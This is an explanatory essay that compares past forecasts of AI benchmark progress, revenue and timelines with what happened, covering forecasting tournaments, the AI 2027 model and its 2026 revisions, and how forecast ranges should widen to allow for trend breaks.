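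The forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57% on MMLU by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports actual scores of 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecasters' ranges. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

The MATH result came from one Google model, Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%. Google published it on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was still 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters missed this jump, but they also underestimated the longer-term rate of progress. They expected just over 50% in June 2025, but the record reached 69.6% by June 2023.

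Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a forecast without that limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The results for June 2023 fell at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, where GPT-4 set the record. One contestant wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months.

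Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that they assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
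| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models contributed to all of them. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. The forecasts were poor in either case, but the link between the misses makes them much weaker evidence against the forecasters.

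The tournament also compared forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters beat neither rule. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This comparison is weak evidence about AI forecasting, because the questions also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, where many quantities hardly changed.

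A trend line predicted AI progress well on ForecastBench, which measures how accurately AI systems predict real events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended a straight line through the systems' scores and projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they reached that level by July 2026. That was about four months earlier than the central forecast, though the range spanned about two years.

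### One-year forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result.

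| Question | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
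| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly as many as should have. (The OSWorld figure may predate a correction that raised the result from 66.3%.) This is much better than in 2021, but the respondents were unusual, and they answered after reasoning models had appeared, so they did not have to predict the change of speed in 2024.

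Some forecasters gave too much weight to a single surprise. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before that announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, nearly twice the actual score.

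The survey's 2026 edition covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run it. Its questions span the whole year, so nobody can fully score the forecasts until 2027.

### Forecasts that reached into 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts and others with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted within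 six months usually took six to eighteen months.

Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but his 2026 forecasts for two benchmarks were still too low. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right in October.

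The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to formally validate the result. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and finding new ideas.

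Todd's ranking is a useful summary, but it doesn't show that company leaders are better forecasters in general. They know about unreleased models and can direct money towards making their own predictions come true. They also make many public statements, so their ranking depends on which ones a reviewer chooses to score.

### Wrong rates, missed breaks and narrow ranges

The median revenue forecast in the AI Digest survey was too low because people extrapolated too slow a growth rate from an outdated starting figure. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, or 1.4 times as much. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold from the starting figure. It actually grew 4.8-fold in 2025, which is also 1.4 times as much, so the two errors contributed about equally to the miss.

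Todd's early forecasts were too low mainly because of a trend break. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the ECI, where the old trend is 6 points a year and the new one is 14, the midpoint would be 10. If the faster pace holds, that forecast would be 6 points too low after eighteen months. The midpoint is a reasonable central forecast for someone who thinks both trends are equally likely, as long as the forecast's range includes both.

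Todd also says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Misreading the scale in this way leads to forecasts that are too low, even when the rate of progress is steady.

A range can be too narrow even when the central forecast is sensible. Steinhardt thinks most inexperienced forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be. In the tournament's first round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. AI passed that level in 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in a later round, after Minerva's result became widely known.

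### Whether most misses were underestimates

Steinhardt's first scoring, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey together include 13 forecasts of benchmark scores or olympiad results, and progress was faster than the central forecast in 11 of them. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least 11 underestimates would be about 1%. But MATH and MMLU each appear twice, the same few models produced many of the results, and two of the forecasts were almost exactly right. The tendency is probably real, but weaker than 11 out of 13 would suggest.

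Organisers also choose which benchmarks to ask about, and they have little reason to pick one that models have already mastered or one on which models will score zero for years. The questions therefore tend to be about benchmarks on the steep part of the S-curve, where a small error in estimating a model's ability produces a large error in the predicted score. Because of this selection, and because companies train models to do well on popular benchmarks, these contests can't show how well people would forecast AI's progress on an ordinary sample of human work.

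Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been more mixed. Respondents to the 2025 survey greatly overestimated public concern about technology. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, and he says there were none. His forecast that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The Forecasting Research Institute also found overestimates outside AI. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but machines removed 0.01 million.

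The tournament found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks to humanity. Neither forecasters who expect AI to transform the world soon nor those who doubt it can use these scores to prove their case.

### A model in which the rate keeps rising

Some forecasters build a changing rate of progress into their models. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman within three years. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for such AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still have a later median if it has a long tail of later dates.

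Part of the supporting research extended METR's 80% time horizon until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineers can, but faster and more cheaply. In one version, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

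As n grows, this total approaches 10T. A first doubling of 4.5 months therefore leads to an infinite time horizon after 45 months. The table compares this curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, starting from 15 minutes:

| Months later | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |

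Neither curve has a jump. After one year they differ by about a fifth, far less than the uncertainty in one of METR's measurements, but after three years they differ by a factor of more than 150. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends on the first doubling time and on how much shorter each doubling is than the last, not on the starting horizon. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, that date would be 90 months away instead of 45.

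A physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, titotal argued that the group put too much weight on the faster-than-exponential curve, that the model fitted past data poorly, and that many curves implying very different futures fit the same data. The group accepted the last point and said that a programming error had caused much of the poor fit.

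But the group defended the curve itself. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length effectively has an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The group also argued that very long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so later doublings should be easier. These are plausible reasons to expect an acceleration eventually, but they don't show whether it will begin at a horizon of one day or one century, and the forecast date depends heavily on that.

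Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic moved the median date for a superhuman coder in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had already chosen a personal median of 2030, later than the model's, partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes. titotal offered no alternative model and advised people to make plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agreed with the advice but replied that people can't avoid guessing, since someone who starts law school, for example, is implicitly betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless.

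### The revisions of 2026

The group has since revised its forecasts repeatedly. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. A forecast can therefore overestimate the speed of progress even when most others underestimate it.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that point, a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development:

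| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three use the same model and much of the same evidence. Their 10% dates are within five months of each other, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. They disagree more about how long progress might take if something goes wrong than about how fast AI could advance if the trend continues. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

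By August the group preferred to base its forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. Forecasts based on time horizons, programmers' speed and company revenue gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. But the group admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

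Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger revision. METR estimated that the speed-up was 2 in total and would have been about 1.2 without AI's help, so AI contributed a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

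The group now expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The model's range for the current rate of progress was probably too narrow, but METR's estimate is uncertain. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low figure that METR considered plausible, AI's factor would be only about 1.2.

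The revised dates also depend on how the group used the new evidence. When it kept only the simulations that matched a factor of 1.7 in November, the median date was February 2027. When it also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the median moved later because the remaining simulations were accelerating less sharply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings but points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. They don't show that automated researchers could soon build AI that beats top experts at almost everything, and building it might require data from many other fields. METR gives a 35% to 65% chance of such AI before 2028. Tadepalli's objection is strongest against that forecast, because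 METR's report contains no direct evidence on whether automated researchers could soon build such AI.

### Stating a rate, a possible break and a range

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by stating the current rate, the chance that it will change and how the forecast's range widens over time. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, based on the length of tasks it can complete doubling every 170 days. He was not very confident in extrapolating that far, because growth in computing power might slow or task length might begin to grow much faster. In a later post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

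The same reservations can go into a numerical range. Suppose a forecaster expects the ECI to rise by 14 points a year, with a typical error of 2 points a year in that rate and 2 points in the score itself. Suppose also that trend breaks arrive at random, once every four years on average, and that a break is equally likely to double or halve the rate. These figures are invented, and the calculation allows only one break. The 80% ranges for the gain are then:

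| Lead time | Central forecast | Chance of a break | Range without breaks | Range with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 points | 22% | 10 to 18 | 10 to 19 |
| 2 years | 28 points | 39% | 22 to 34 | 19 to 43 |
| 3 years | 42 points | 53% | 34 to 50 | 27 to 71 |

The possibility of a break hardly affects the one-year range but makes the three-year range almost three times as wide. It also makes the range lopsided, because doubling the rate adds 14 points a year while halving it removes only 7.
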